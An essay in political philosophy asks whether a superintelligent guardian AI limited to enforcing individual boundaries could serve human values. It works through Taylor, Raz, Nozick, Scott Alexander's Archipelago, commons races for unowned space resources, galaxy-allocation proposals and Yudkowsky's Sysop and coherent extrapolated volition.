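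A libertarian can accept most of this and still reject the conclusion. People need food more urgently than they need universities, and farmers mostly supply it by trade. We can't infer from people's need for something who has to pay for it, or whether anyone may force them to. Taylor's argument is much stronger if a free culture would decay without compulsory support, which is a factual question his essay doesn't settle.

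In *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979), Taylor compares Britain with Albania, whose communist government had banned religion. Albania probably had fewer traffic lights per person. Most people cross junctions every day, while many worship once a week or never, so British traffic lights may well have stopped more individual acts than the Albanian ban did. Nobody concludes that Albania was freer, because worship matters more to people than driving through a junction without waiting. Taylor infers that we cannot compare amounts of negative liberty without judging which purposes are important.

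Someone has to write the guardian's list of boundaries, even if, as a defender could say, the guardian only enforces the list and will never measure liberty itself. If church bells ring at six in the morning, the list's author must decide whether the sound crosses the neighbors' boundaries, and it is hard to see how to do that without comparing the importance of worship and sleep.

Taylor also argues that fear or spite can make a person less free, and that the person is not always the best judge of when this has happened. Designers have good reason not to follow him here, because a guardian that overruled people because it understood their real purposes would be the kind of ruler Berlin warned about. Designers can reject this part of his argument and still accept that the traffic lights example raises a problem.

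### Goods that nobody can have alone

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom*, imagines a man who falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there with enough food to survive. He can decide when to eat and when to scratch his ear, but almost nothing else. If nobody pushed him, he has no complaint that a boundary-only guardian would recognize. Raz thinks the man lacks autonomy, meaning control over the course of his own life, because autonomy requires an adequate range of worthwhile options.

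Most options people care about depend on what other people do. Nobody can be a lawyer without courts or play a symphony without an orchestra. Raz is especially interested in collective goods, such as living in a tolerant or well-educated society, which no individual can secure alone and which cannot be divided among individuals. He adds that nobody has an individual right to these goods, because one person's interest in them is not enough to impose duties on everyone else. That makes his argument harder to answer than Taylor's. A designer worried about the man in the pit could expand his rights to include rescue, but no list of individual rights can include a tolerant society.

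Some AI researchers make a similar complaint about how their field represents human values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a ranking of preferences records what people choose but not why, and cannot represent shared norms well. In one of its examples, political pressure makes everyone argue about schools' test scores, and the collective aim of raising creative citizens is never discussed. The paper proposes richer models of value, which it calls mostly theoretical so far. A boundary-only guardian would need even less information than a preference ranking contains, because it only needs to track who is entitled to what and who consented. Its designers would see this as an advantage, because a guardian with no information about people's ideals cannot enforce them.

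### Persuasion instead of law

Kymlicka accepts that people need a rich culture to choose from, but in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* he denies that the state must decide which parts of it deserve to survive. People can judge ways of life in churches, clubs, universities and families, and can support the ones they admire with their own time and money. He also worries that if officials did the judging, groups that know how to talk to officials would do well, and unpopular minorities would have to explain themselves to people who do not understand them.

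Kymlicka's answer fits the monastery that lost its compulsory grain levy. If the monks can persuade fifty more households to join the thirty that still give, their way of life survives. If they can't, Kymlicka could say that their neighbors have judged monastic life not worth ten sacks of grain. Some neighbors may value the monastery and hope that others will support it, but that is a free-rider problem, which is separate from whether the state should rank ways of life.

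However, Kymlicka, like Patten, defends neutrality without limiting the state to enforcing boundaries. He would let it ensure that people have an adequate range of options, for instance by giving tax credits to those who support cultural activities of their choice. A guardian that only enforces boundaries collects no taxes, so it could not offer these credits.

### A framework for utopias

The main libertarian defense is that people who want a shared way of life should live it together. Nozick develops this idea in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He lists people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and doubts that one society could be best for them all.

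Nozick asks his reader to imagine being able to create any world by describing it, including its inhabitants. The inhabitants are rational and have the same power, so they can leave for worlds they imagine themselves. A world is stable only if nobody in it can imagine a lasting world they would rather live in. If you create a world in which you are emperor, your subjects will leave for one just like it but without an emperor. You can stay in a stable world only if the others gain at least as much from having you there as they give you.

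Nobody can create real people this way. Real communities have to find members and land, and they have neighbors. Nozick thinks the nearest practical equivalent is a large number of communities that anyone may found, join or leave, and that the government needed to protect them is the minimal state. Because its members have accepted the rules, a community may ban alcohol or hold all property in common, even though the minimal state may impose neither on its citizens. Nozick says the framework is libertarian, although the communities within it need not be.

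He also identifies who would dislike the framework. It suits utopians very well if they want their ideal community to exist but don't mind other people living differently. Missionary utopians want everyone to join but will rely on persuasion, which the framework allows. Imperialistic utopians would dislike it because it stops them from forcing everyone into one pattern. A guardian that enforced the framework would therefore treat an ideal of the good society as legitimate only when it applied to volunteers.

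### Archipelago

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) credits Nozick with the same utopia. Alexander had come up with it independently for an online role-playing game in which he had absolute power. About two dozen players founded liberal democracies, monastic orders, socialist communes and a tribe of violent cannibals. The game faded after about a year, when several major players left.

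*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the later version of the essay, on Slate Star Codex Abridged, begins with the difficulty that indirect harms pose for liberals. A cigarette billboard doesn't attack or rob anyone, but it may cause more people to smoke and die. If the law forbids only violence and theft, it must ignore the billboard. If it also forbids indirect harms, opponents of gay marriage and opponents of religious schools will each claim that the other side is harming society, and they will never stop arguing.

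Alexander imagines a wizard who reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any group that wants to settle one. People who hate billboards can live where there are none. The wizard then sets up a central government, UniGov, whose powers go beyond stopping wars.

| What UniGov does | Would a boundary-only guardian do it? |
|---|---|
| Stops communities from invading one another | Yes |
| Stops carbon emissions that threaten other communities | Yes, if emissions count as a crossing |
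| Stops outsiders from sending in media or technology that a community rejects | Only if a community has a boundary of its own |
| Gives free transport to anyone who wants to leave | It would stop others from holding them, but would not pay for the trip |
| Regulates child-rearing and teaches every child about other communities | It would only prevent abuse |
| May charge higher taxes to people who leave a high-tax community after benefiting from it | Only if they had agreed to pay |

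Alexander still calls UniGov "the perfect minarchist night watchman state", meaning a minimal state, though he makes exceptions for children and for evening out taxes. He also mentions redistribution from richer communities to poorer ones when he discusses racial separatism. With these additions, Archipelago answers Taylor and Raz much better than a boundary-only mandate would, but mostly because UniGov does things the mandate forbids.

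The rule about media shows why it matters who counts as an agent. Suppose an island bans novels and a resident orders one from abroad. If the island itself has a boundary, the seller has crossed it. If only people have boundaries, no boundary has been crossed, because the seller and the resident both consented. A contract can solve this for the founders, who each agreed to the ban when they arrived, but not for their children, who did not agree to it.

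### Children

Alexander imagines a couple who start a conservative Christian community and have a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can walk into a UniGov embassy and ask for a ticket out. If her neighbors try to stop her, or threaten her family, UniGov destroys their city. But Alexander recognizes that a younger child might not know she can leave, or might believe that leaving would betray her family. So UniGov sends every child a teacher with a list of other communities and directions to the nearest representative.

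Nozick notices the same problem but does not resolve it. He says that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, but that their home community may think it vital that they not hear about the sexual freedom a hundred miles away.

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The parents believed that high school would threaten their religious way of life. Justice William Douglas wrote in a partial dissent that the court should have asked the children what they wanted.

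A guardian would have to choose between these positions. If children fall within their parents' boundary, it can leave their education alone, but some of them will grow up with a right to leave that they can't realistically use. If children have their own claim to learn about other ways of life, the guardian has to provide lessons, and so has a duty to promote positive liberty. The lessons would also change the communities. Alexander wants the lessons to offer a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", and the founders of a strict religious island would reasonably ask who decides what counts as one.

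### The price of leaving

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas also pictures society as an archipelago. According to A Thousand Nations, he thinks a liberal political order can contain illiberal communities, and that preventing people from voluntarily forming them would itself be illiberal. If the central authority will not reform harsh communities, their members depend heavily on being able to leave.

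Alexander doubts that exit rights work well in practice. Americans can move to another state by renting a room there. Canada has a similar economy, and many Americans prefer its policies. But very few move for political reasons, because they have jobs, houses, friends and families where they are. He asks, "What if we held an exit rights party, and nobody came?" He thinks the people who find it easiest to leave a country are refugees with nothing to lose and rich people who can live anywhere.

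The right to leave protects people only from treatment that is worse for them than leaving. If losing its home, work and friends would be as bad for a family as losing $30,000, a council can impose rules that the family would pay $25,000 to escape, and the family will still stay. A free ticket would make leaving a little easier, but no guardian can bring the family's friends along.

Enforcing property rights can make leaving a community more costly. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), a Hutterite colony, a Christian community that holds all its property in common, had expelled members who joined another church. They asked the Supreme Court of Canada for a share of the assets they had worked for. The court refused because they had agreed to the colony's rules, so they were free to go but with little or nothing to show for their years of work. A boundary-only guardian would presumably rule the same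 way.

Leaving also affects the people who stay. If the richest third of a town moves to a new community, the remaining residents have a smaller tax base and are less likely to be able to afford a move themselves. A guardian would not count this as a boundary crossing, since nobody took anything from the people who stayed.

Alexander's more modest suggestion is to let society split into subcultures, many of them online, which people can join without moving house. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten, his later blog, suggests that many people already do this. The reader describes a sword-fighting hobby with a large, close community that acquaintances hardly notice, and wonders how many softball teams and knitting circles are similar. This is only an anecdote, but it supports Kymlicka's view that people build shared lives without help from the law. It doesn't address shared ways of life that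 need streets, schools or a common calendar.

### Projects that need everybody

Quebec's language laws bar most French-speaking and immigrant parents from sending their children to publicly funded English schools. Taylor points out in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) that this policy aims to ensure there will be a French-speaking community in future generations, not just to let today's French speakers use their language. An island in Archipelago could have such a law, but it could not stop its young people from leaving for a richer English-speaking island, so the project would last only as long as enough of them stayed.

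Some projects fail if even a few people refuse to join. For example, most people might want humanity to remain a single biological species, while a minority want to redesign their descendants. If altering one's own embryos crosses nobody's boundary, the framework lets the minority do what they want. The majority can keep their own islands unaltered, but humanity will still divide. To prevent this by persuasion, they would have to convince everyone, permanently, because a few couples are enough to cause the division.

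The majority's loss does not prove that the framework is unfair, because a worldwide ban would disappoint the minority just as badly and no rule can satisfy both sides. The framework could also be defended on the grounds that the majority were wrong to want control over other people's families, but that is a moral judgment about whose wishes should count, and plenty of people who care about the future of the species would reject it. The framework is neutral between projects that volunteers can carry out by themselves, but it favors them over projects that need everyone to take part.

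### Who values liberty most?

Defenders of the guardian might answer that nearly everyone values being left alone, whatever else they value. The largest body of data on this question comes from Iyer, Koleva and colleagues (2012). *Understanding Libertarian Morality* analyzed surveys answered on YourMorals.org between 2007 and 2011 by 157,804 people who had grown up in the United States. Of these, 11,994 chose "libertarian" from a list of political labels, 97,021 chose a liberal label and 21,278 a conservative one. The study compared these three groups on 16 measures of values, personality and social attachment. The number of respondents varied by survey, and only 3,732 people answered the questions about liberty.

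The average scores on the moral questionnaires, which run from 0 to 5, were as follows.

| Moral concern | Libertarians | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 2.73 | 3.68 | 3.03 |
| Fairness | 3.09 | 3.76 | 3.02 |
| Loyalty to one's group | 2.25 | 2.14 | 3.12 |
| Respect for authority | 2.16 | 2.12 | 3.32 |
| Purity | 1.35 | 1.37 | 3.00 |
| Lifestyle liberty | 4.47 | 3.89 | 3.51 |
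| Economic liberty | 4.27 | 2.32 | 3.88 |

Libertarians scored highest on both kinds of liberty and fairly low on everything else. They also identified less with their communities than the other two groups, which fits the suspicion that a mandate to enforce only boundaries appeals most to people who want few ties to others.

The liberty scores give the guardian's defenders some support. One lifestyle item reads that everyone should be free to do as they choose unless they infringe on the equal freedom of others, which is close to a boundary-only mandate. All three groups scored well above the middle of the lifestyle scale. In a separate survey of about 10,000 people, all three groups gave their highest rating to self-direction, meaning independent thought and action.

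They disagreed much more about economic liberty, which includes the right of successful business owners to enjoy their wealth as they see fit. Liberals scored about two and a half standard deviations below libertarians, a very large gap for a survey of this kind. So people who agree that everyone should be free within their own boundaries may still disagree about how much of the economy those boundaries cover. Liberals also cared a good deal about harm and fairness, and conservatives about loyalty, authority and purity. Both groups could want a guardian to protect liberty and do other things as well.

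The participants were volunteers, most of whom had read about the research or searched online for something related to morality, and more than 60 percent were liberals. The libertarians were 80 percent male and mostly white and college-educated. Iyer and colleagues say they cannot estimate what share of all libertarians hold a given view, and that their correlations don't establish causation. The differences between groups are somewhat more reliable, since they appear among men and women separately. But the researchers wrote the liberty questions after libertarians complained that the older questionnaire missed their main value, and the lifestyle scale has only three items, which aren't strongly correlated with one another.

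The survey also covers only people who grew up in one unusually individualistic country. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari et al., 2023) presents a newer moral questionnaire developed with data from 25 populations, but it has no scale for liberty, so it cannot show how much people elsewhere value it. *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) is older but more useful here. It compares samples of teachers from 56 countries and students from 54, and reports that people consistently gave the most importance to self-direction, benevolence towards those close to them, and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. A boundary-only guardian would protect self-direction against interference but leave much of the other two to private effort.

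## Races for resources that nobody owns

The arguments so far concern people who already have bodies, homes or communities for a guardian to protect. But almost everything in the universe has no owner. A company that lands on an unclaimed asteroid takes nothing from anyone, and if it spends half its wealth to get there first, it spends only its own property. A guardian that only enforces boundaries has no reason to stop it, or to stop ten companies from doing the same, even if all ten end up poorer than if they had drawn lots for the asteroid. This is a commons race, a competition to seize unowned resources first, in which the competitors waste part of what they seize.

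### Ten companies and one asteroid

Suppose the asteroid is worth $100 million and ten equally capable companies want it. Each decides how much to spend on its rocket, nobody gets the money back, and a company's chance of arriving first equals its share of everyone's spending. If one company spends *x*, the others spend *Y* between them and the prize is worth *V*, the company's expected profit is

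*V* × *x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

The company keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected prize, which happens when *V* × *Y*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. If there are *n* equal companies, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, so each company spends *x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*² and together they spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

Ten companies therefore spend $9 million each, or $90 million in total, to win $100 million. Each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize, so its expected profit is only $1 million. If they each spent $1 million instead, their chances would be the same and each would have an expected profit of $9 million. But when the other nine spend $1 million each, a company does best by spending $21 million, which gives it a 70 percent chance of winning and an expected profit of $49 million. Two rivals would waste half the value of the prize, and a hundred would waste 99 percent of it.

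Real races may waste less than this. The companies might invent better engines along the way, or one might be so far ahead that the others hardly try.

Protecting the winner's property after the race saves less than the cost of defending it, because companies spend more on the race when the prize is worth more. Suppose that without a guardian the winner would have to spend $50 million defending the asteroid. Winning is then worth only $50 million, so the ten companies spend a total of $45 million on the race, and the race and the defense together cost $95 million. With a guardian, nobody needs to pay for defense, but winning is worth the full $100 million, so the companies spend $90 million on the race. The guardian therefore reduces total spending by only $5 million.

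The companies could sign a contract to draw lots, and the guardian would enforce it. But if nine of them promise not to launch, the tenth can get the asteroid with its cheapest rocket, so every company would like to be the one that didn't sign. They could make the contract binding only once all ten sign, but then each would have a veto, like the factory's neighbors under the consent rule.

### Hanson's wildfire

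In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) works out how such a race might go between the stars. His colonists travel in "seeds", each of which lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and grows into a colony that launches more seeds. He assumes that colonies differ in what they value, or come to differ, and that each can act on its own values. He also assumes that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first seed to land at one gets it. Enforcement seems to him especially hard when seeds fly at a large fraction of the speed of light. Finally, he assumes that technology has stopped changing and that the expansion has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

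Selection favors the colonists who sustain the highest average speed, counting the time they spend growing before they launch. For example, suppose oases are 50 light-years apart, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and one seed in 500 survives the 100-year flight. A colony's strategy is how long it grows before launching its seeds.

| Years of growth before launch | Seeds launched | Average number that survive | Average speed of advance |
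|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 2 | 25 percent of light speed |
| 80 | 500 | 1 | 28 percent of light speed |
| 60 | 250 | 0.5 | The line dies out |

After 1,800 years, the colonists who wait 100 years have traveled 450 light-years, and those who wait 80 years have traveled 500. The colonists who wait less reach the empty oases first, even though the others may have far more colonies. In general, if colonists at the front have more than one surviving seed per oasis, some of them can trade the surplus for speed and pull ahead. Hanson concludes that at a stable front, on average only one seed launched from each oasis survives to colonize another.

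So the leading colonists turn whatever resources they can use quickly into seeds, and lose nearly all of the seeds. They also use a lot of resources to make seeds tougher. If the risk of destruction is the same for every light-year, a seed twice as hard to destroy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving a journey that an ordinary seed has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. A colony would then use up to a thousand times as many resources to make the tougher seed.

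Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Most starlight might remain because collecting it takes too long to help anyone keep up. He was trying to explain why astronomers see so many unused resources and no aliens, and in his model a wave of colonists could have passed our solar system by. The model therefore doesn't predict that a race would consume everything. He also admits to having hardly considered slower colonists with other values, who could arrive later and use what the first wave left.

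The model depends on selection over many generations. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range settlement, which takes few generations and uses limited resources. But the paper acknowledges that its long-range model isn't optimized for speed and that competition might lead settlers to other strategies. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, says it is unclear how much a race would waste, because it may not be feasible to harvest most of a star's energy quickly and use it to speed up probes. In the worst case, the waste could still destroy much of the future's value.

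Hanson does not think such a race is inevitable. Hanson (2008) points out in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but that they compete on larger scales. What our descendants do in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. A guardian AI could provide that coordination, but a boundary-only mandate would forbid it from doing so. Designers who want it to prevent races have to add a rule for that.

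### Falling behind without being robbed

A race can also change what sort of people exist at the end. A post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) imagines two neighboring civilizations that start colonizing space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible and produce much less happiness, or even misery. The post asks how great the Locusts' advantage would be, and how much of the universe would support worthwhile lives instead of being used as fuel.

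The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one of his scenarios, minds running on computers hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized programs because it is efficient, until nobody conscious is left. In another, art, friendship, humor and play no longer give a competitive advantage. Bostrom suggests that people evolved some of these activities partly to show off abilities that are hard to fake, and future agents may find more efficient ways to prove how capable they are. Agents without these activities would then outcompete the rest, and might build a very advanced society that contains nobody whose welfare matters.

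Even a small advantage in growth rate, if it lasts, lets one population far outnumber another. Suppose two populations start out equal, and one grows by 2 percent a year because it has no music or parties, while the other has both and grows by 1.8 percent. After 1,000 years the first is about seven times as large as the second, and after 5,000 years about 18,000 times as large, without having crossed any boundary.

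Bostrom argues that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which kinds of agents do well. This would take a singleton, his word for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a superintelligent machine, and it could allow a great deal of variety. A guardian AI would also be a singleton. A boundary-only mandate would give it the power Bostrom thinks necessary but forbid it to use it to influence which kinds of agents do well.

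In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander finds the same pattern in ordinary life. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would make $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, which wipes out all the profits. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone runs one, each farm makes $700. But a farmer who switches his off makes $999 while the others make $699, and soon they switch theirs off too. If nobody owns the lake, a boundary-only guardian has no boundary to enforce. Alexander thinks human values will survive this kind of competition only if a "gardener", something that shares those values, is powerful enough to control it.

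Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025) asks whether good values could compete in the long run even if people learned to build AIs that reliably do what they want. One reason for hope is that good people can copy a successful strategy now and pursue what they value later. The Eudaimonians could expand as fast as the Locusts and build their cities behind the front. This works less well if keeping up means burning the materials they need for the cities, or if the Eudaimonians refuse to launch 500 crewed ships expecting only one to arrive.

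The guardian would help the Eudaimonians too, because Locusts could not take a star that the Eudaimonians already held. Slow growers would lose only what was still unowned and whatever they chose to sell. If every star had an owner from the beginning, growing faster would help a Locust gain territory only by letting it make better offers.

### Handing out the stars first

Defenders of the guardian can therefore say that the problem is that nobody owns the stars, and that someone should assign them before anyone launches. Landing on another person's star would then be a boundary crossing, and the guardian would turn the ship around. If each of the ten companies had owned a tenth of the asteroid from the start, they would have saved the whole $90 million. This is a good answer to the complaint about waste, but someone has to decide who gets what. Theories like Locke's, on which people acquire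 things by using them, don't help much with galaxies that nobody has reached.

The choice of rule makes a large difference. Suppose there are ten people and 100 galaxies. An investor has $91, and the other nine people, including a rocket builder, have $1 each. In the auction below, everyone bids all their money and the auctioneer divides the proceeds equally.

| Rule | Investor ends with | Rocket builder ends with | Each of the other eight ends with |
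|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10 galaxies and $91 | 10 galaxies and $1 | 10 galaxies and $1 |
| Auction | 91 galaxies and $10 | 1 galaxy and $10 | 1 galaxy and $10 |
| First possession | $91 | 100 galaxies, minus the fuel | $1 |
| Shares in proportion to present wealth | 91 galaxies and $91 | 1 galaxy and $1 | 1 galaxy and $1 |

Dividing the universe into equal shares requires deciding who gets one. The reachable universe holds roughly as much matter as 20 billion galaxies like ours, or 2.5 galaxies for each of the 8 billion people alive. If only they receive shares, a child born the day after the division gets nothing. But if every new person receives a share, anyone who can copy himself on a computer has a reason to make as many copies as possible, and people would race to copy themselves instead of racing to launch rockets.

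An auction gives galaxies to the people who will pay most for them, who may have the best plans or just the most money. The result also depends heavily on what happens to the proceeds. If the auctioneer in the example kept the $100, nine people would have one galaxy each and no money.

A guardian can enforce first possession only if someone has decided that arriving first confers ownership. Without that decision, it has no basis for turning away a second ship that arrives at the same place. The rule can seem neutral because nobody has to hand anything out, but it favors whoever has the best rockets at the time. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that the rule could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority, and recommends delaying decisions about how to govern space.

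Dividing space according to present wealth would prevent a race between rockets, and powerful people would have little reason to resist it. But it would also extend the effects of every old conquest, lucky investment and inheritance to places those events had nothing to do with. For example, someone whose grandparents lost their farm to a corrupt official would get fewer galaxies because of that loss.

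The guardian could enforce any of these allocations within its mandate, so the people who choose the allocation decide how to distribute nearly everything that exists.

### The dispute over AI 2040

In July 2026 people began to argue about a fairly concrete version of this decision. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The forecasters who wrote it call it a recommendation, not a prediction. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team moved its ideas about space from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. The team worried that Washington policymakers would find auctions for galaxies weird.

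In the epilogue, people receive claims to space and can trade them for assets on Earth. Some buy up other people's galaxies, so wealth from before superintelligence turns into permanent ownership of much of the universe. The people with the least become a permanent underclass, though a very rich one by the standards of 2026. The supplement considers ways to reduce this inequality. People might have to wait before selling their claims, which its authors find somewhat paternalistic, or might receive 10 percent of the resources now, 10 percent in a century and 10 percent in a millennium. The epilogue also mentions a plan to reserve 10 percent for people who have behaved altruistically.

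One critic would be grateful for the future in the scenario but refuses to accept a permanent underclass in exchange for it. He argues that the inequality would affect how long people live. A second mansion adds little to the first, but a mind needs energy for every year it runs, and 1,000 galaxies hold about 1,000 times as much usable energy as one. The owner of 1,000 galaxies could therefore live about 1,000 times as long as the owner of one. The critic concedes that even the poorer owner would live for an extremely long time, and people could reasonably disagree about how much the lost years matter.

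The critic would rather give people shares that they can never sell, pledge as collateral or lease for a thousand years. He points out that the law already stops people from selling their organs or selling themselves into slavery. He also cites Russia, which gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed. Many citizens sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies.

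A boundary-only guardian could not forbid a sale between two willing adults who fully owned their galaxies. But whoever first allocates the galaxies could grant a right to use them but not to sell them, and the guardian would then enforce that limit like any other boundary. Libertarians would probably object that this is not full ownership.

Another reader doubted that most people would sell their galaxies. World wealth is about $60,000 per person, so even if buyers gave up everything on Earth, they could offer the average person only that much for 2.5 galaxies. People would also have little need to sell, because in the scenario everyone receives a public dividend that reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035. But the same growth could make the rich far richer, and someone who doesn't care what happens a billion light-years away might sell for very little.

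The allocation could also start a race long before any rocket leaves. The supplement acknowledges that if people expect bargaining power to determine their shares, they will spend the years of fastest AI progress competing for power instead of cooperating to reduce the risks. The critic says that the epilogue encourages this, because people who expect their wealth to buy galaxies will take reckless bets to get rich in time. They are in the same position as the ten companies, except that they might save money by skipping safety tests instead of building cheaper rockets. Equal shares that nobody could sell would remove most of this incentive, although people would still fight over whether to adopt them.

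Someone also has to decide whether the shares go to people or to governments. One writer worried that China might receive a share of the universe proportional to its population and that a dictator could then rule that share forever. A guardian that treated the state as the owner would keep outsiders from interfering, while one that treated each citizen as an owner would have to protect the citizens from the dictator.

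*On Owning Galaxies*, an essay from January 2026, considers the argument moot. It describes property rights as "entries in government databases" that somebody must always back with power, and it expects a superintelligence to overthrow whoever does so now. A reply grants that nobody would own anything if the AI had hostile goals. But it argues that companies might build systems that obey the law and serve their users, in which case money and property could survive because nobody had the time or the power to replace them.

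According to *Dos Capital*, wise investors would end up owning galaxies only if humans remained the main owners of capital, governments never redistributed much, and everyone respected private property indefinitely, however much one person owned. A boundary-only guardian AI that started from the present distribution of wealth would enforce the last two conditions itself.

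## From enforcing rights to extrapolated volition, 2001–2004

The idea of dividing space equally and having a superintelligence protect the shares goes back at least to 2001. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, written that year, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a guardian that would let people do almost anything except harm or coerce one another. By the time he wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he was no longer willing to give an AI that rule or any other list of rights. He wanted it to work out what humanity would wish for after learning and thinking more, and to let the answer decide what rights people have.

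### The Sysop

Yudkowsky called his guardian the Sysop, an old word for the person who runs a computer system. He described it as a "living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It would manage all the matter in the Solar System as an operating system manages a computer, and do whatever people asked within the rules of citizenship. It would refuse to kill someone, to give anyone more than their share of the Solar System's resources, or to move a person's mind onto a computer against their will.

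Individuals would decide everything else. Someone who hated interference could do what he liked with his own matter and never notice the Sysop, unless he tried to build a laser aimed at a neighbor's house and got an "illegal operation" error. The Sysop would stop people only to protect somebody else, but it would also help people who asked, for instance by making them superintelligent, so it would do more than enforce boundaries.

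Yudkowsky wanted one guardian for everybody because of two problems he saw in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in independent communities called polises. If every polis had its own AI and new AIs kept appearing, one of them would eventually attack the rest. If one new AI in a hundred were an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor among 200 would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Perfect defenses would stop an attack but create a worse problem, because a ruler could torture people inside his own polis and nobody outside could rescue them.

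A "hell polis" could also appear in Nozick's framework for utopias if the central power protected communities but never checked what happened inside them. The Sysop would check, and it would step in if anyone used a private world to create a conscious being and abuse it. Owning a computer would therefore not mean owning the minds that ran on it. Someone who believes that software cannot suffer would see this intervention as an invasion of their property.

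Everyone alive would be offered an equal share of the Solar System, about one six-billionth in 2001. To keep people from racing to copy themselves, Yudkowsky suggested dividing it only once and requiring anyone who created a new citizen to give that citizen a minimum living space. A person whose share equaled 1,000 of these spaces could make at most 999 copies, and only he and his copies would be poorer. This deals with copying, but later generations would still depend on what their creators gave them.

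He also thought it would be fair to leave Earth to people who wanted to remain ordinary humans, if their share of the population was at least as large as Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. Counting the Sun, Earth has about three millionths of the mass, so 18,000 people would have been enough. But measuring shares by mass gives every ton the same value, and many people who moved to space would still care who controlled Jerusalem.

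### Who would choose the Sysop?

The writer Damien Broderick found the idea offensive, whatever it was called. Yudkowsky replied in a mailing-list post, *Re: The Politics of Dancing* (2001), that people fear a powerful mind because the only minds they know are human. He thought a superintelligence's motives could be as "solid and impartial as physical law".

This claim is about enforcement, and it may be right, since gravity treats a monk and a trader alike. But unlike gravity, the Sysop's rules are something somebody would have to choose, and a monk who lost his monastery could reasonably ask why they had chosen those rules.

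Yudkowsky answered that the programmers would not make the choice. In the same reply he called the Sysop "a *prediction*, not a *decision*". He expected a friendly superintelligence to conclude that people needed a Sysop, and in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001) he said it would give up the role if the arrangement failed. *Creating Friendly AI* mentions some facts that could change its mind. For example, people who simply hate Sysops might suffer more frustration than the victims in hell polises. A strict libertarian could not accept that comparison, because it makes protection from torture depend on how much other people dislike the Sysop.

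### Doubts about consent

By 2004 Yudkowsky had changed his mind about consent too. He told a reader that he used to be a libertarian who ruled out "even the smallest nonconsensual touch", but said, "I learned more, thought longer, and now I'm not sure." He believed that a world in which nobody could affect anyone without permission would lose much of human nature, including some of the good parts.

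He doesn't say which parts, but examples include a stranger's joke, a rival's better idea and a baby's crying, which all affect people who never agreed to them. These examples are a good reason to reject a ban on every unwanted effect, but a weaker objection to an ordinary boundary-only mandate, which forbids assault and theft and allows jokes.

Infants are a harder case. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, since that plan comes from its genes and parents. An AI that served only the baby's own wishes might turn it into a very powerful infant. To avoid this, a guardian has to let adults shape a child without the child's consent, and someone has to decide how far they may go.

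His main reason was fear of a permanent mistake. He argued that if an AI starts by giving each person a protected sphere, nobody can later change the rules for how the spheres interact, whereas if it starts with a collective decision, people can still choose to give everyone a sphere. Defenders of boundaries could reply that people may change any rule by unanimous agreement, but that would give each of eight billion people a veto, like the factory's neighbors under the consent rule. Yudkowsky conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a system that allows coercion, and his argument from caution does not excuse him.

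### What the AI extrapolates

Yudkowsky introduces his alternative with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him the box he asks for wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is for box A, from his volition, which is for box B because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

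Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this to all of humanity. An AI would model people's minds and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would include the effects they would have on one another, because people grow up among others. Suppose Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but Fred hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and he would later be horrified by the killing. The AI would then leave the killing out of Fred's volition, along with any other desire that Fred would not want it to count.

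The AI then looks for coherence, meaning strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes without strong opposition. Three quantities affect how much it can rely on a wish.

- Spread is unpredictability. If chance events will decide whether you want a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas has spread.
- Muddle is inconsistency. You would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't.
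- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now. At a short distance you would readily agree, at a medium distance you would need a long education first, and at a long distance you would find the wish incomprehensible.

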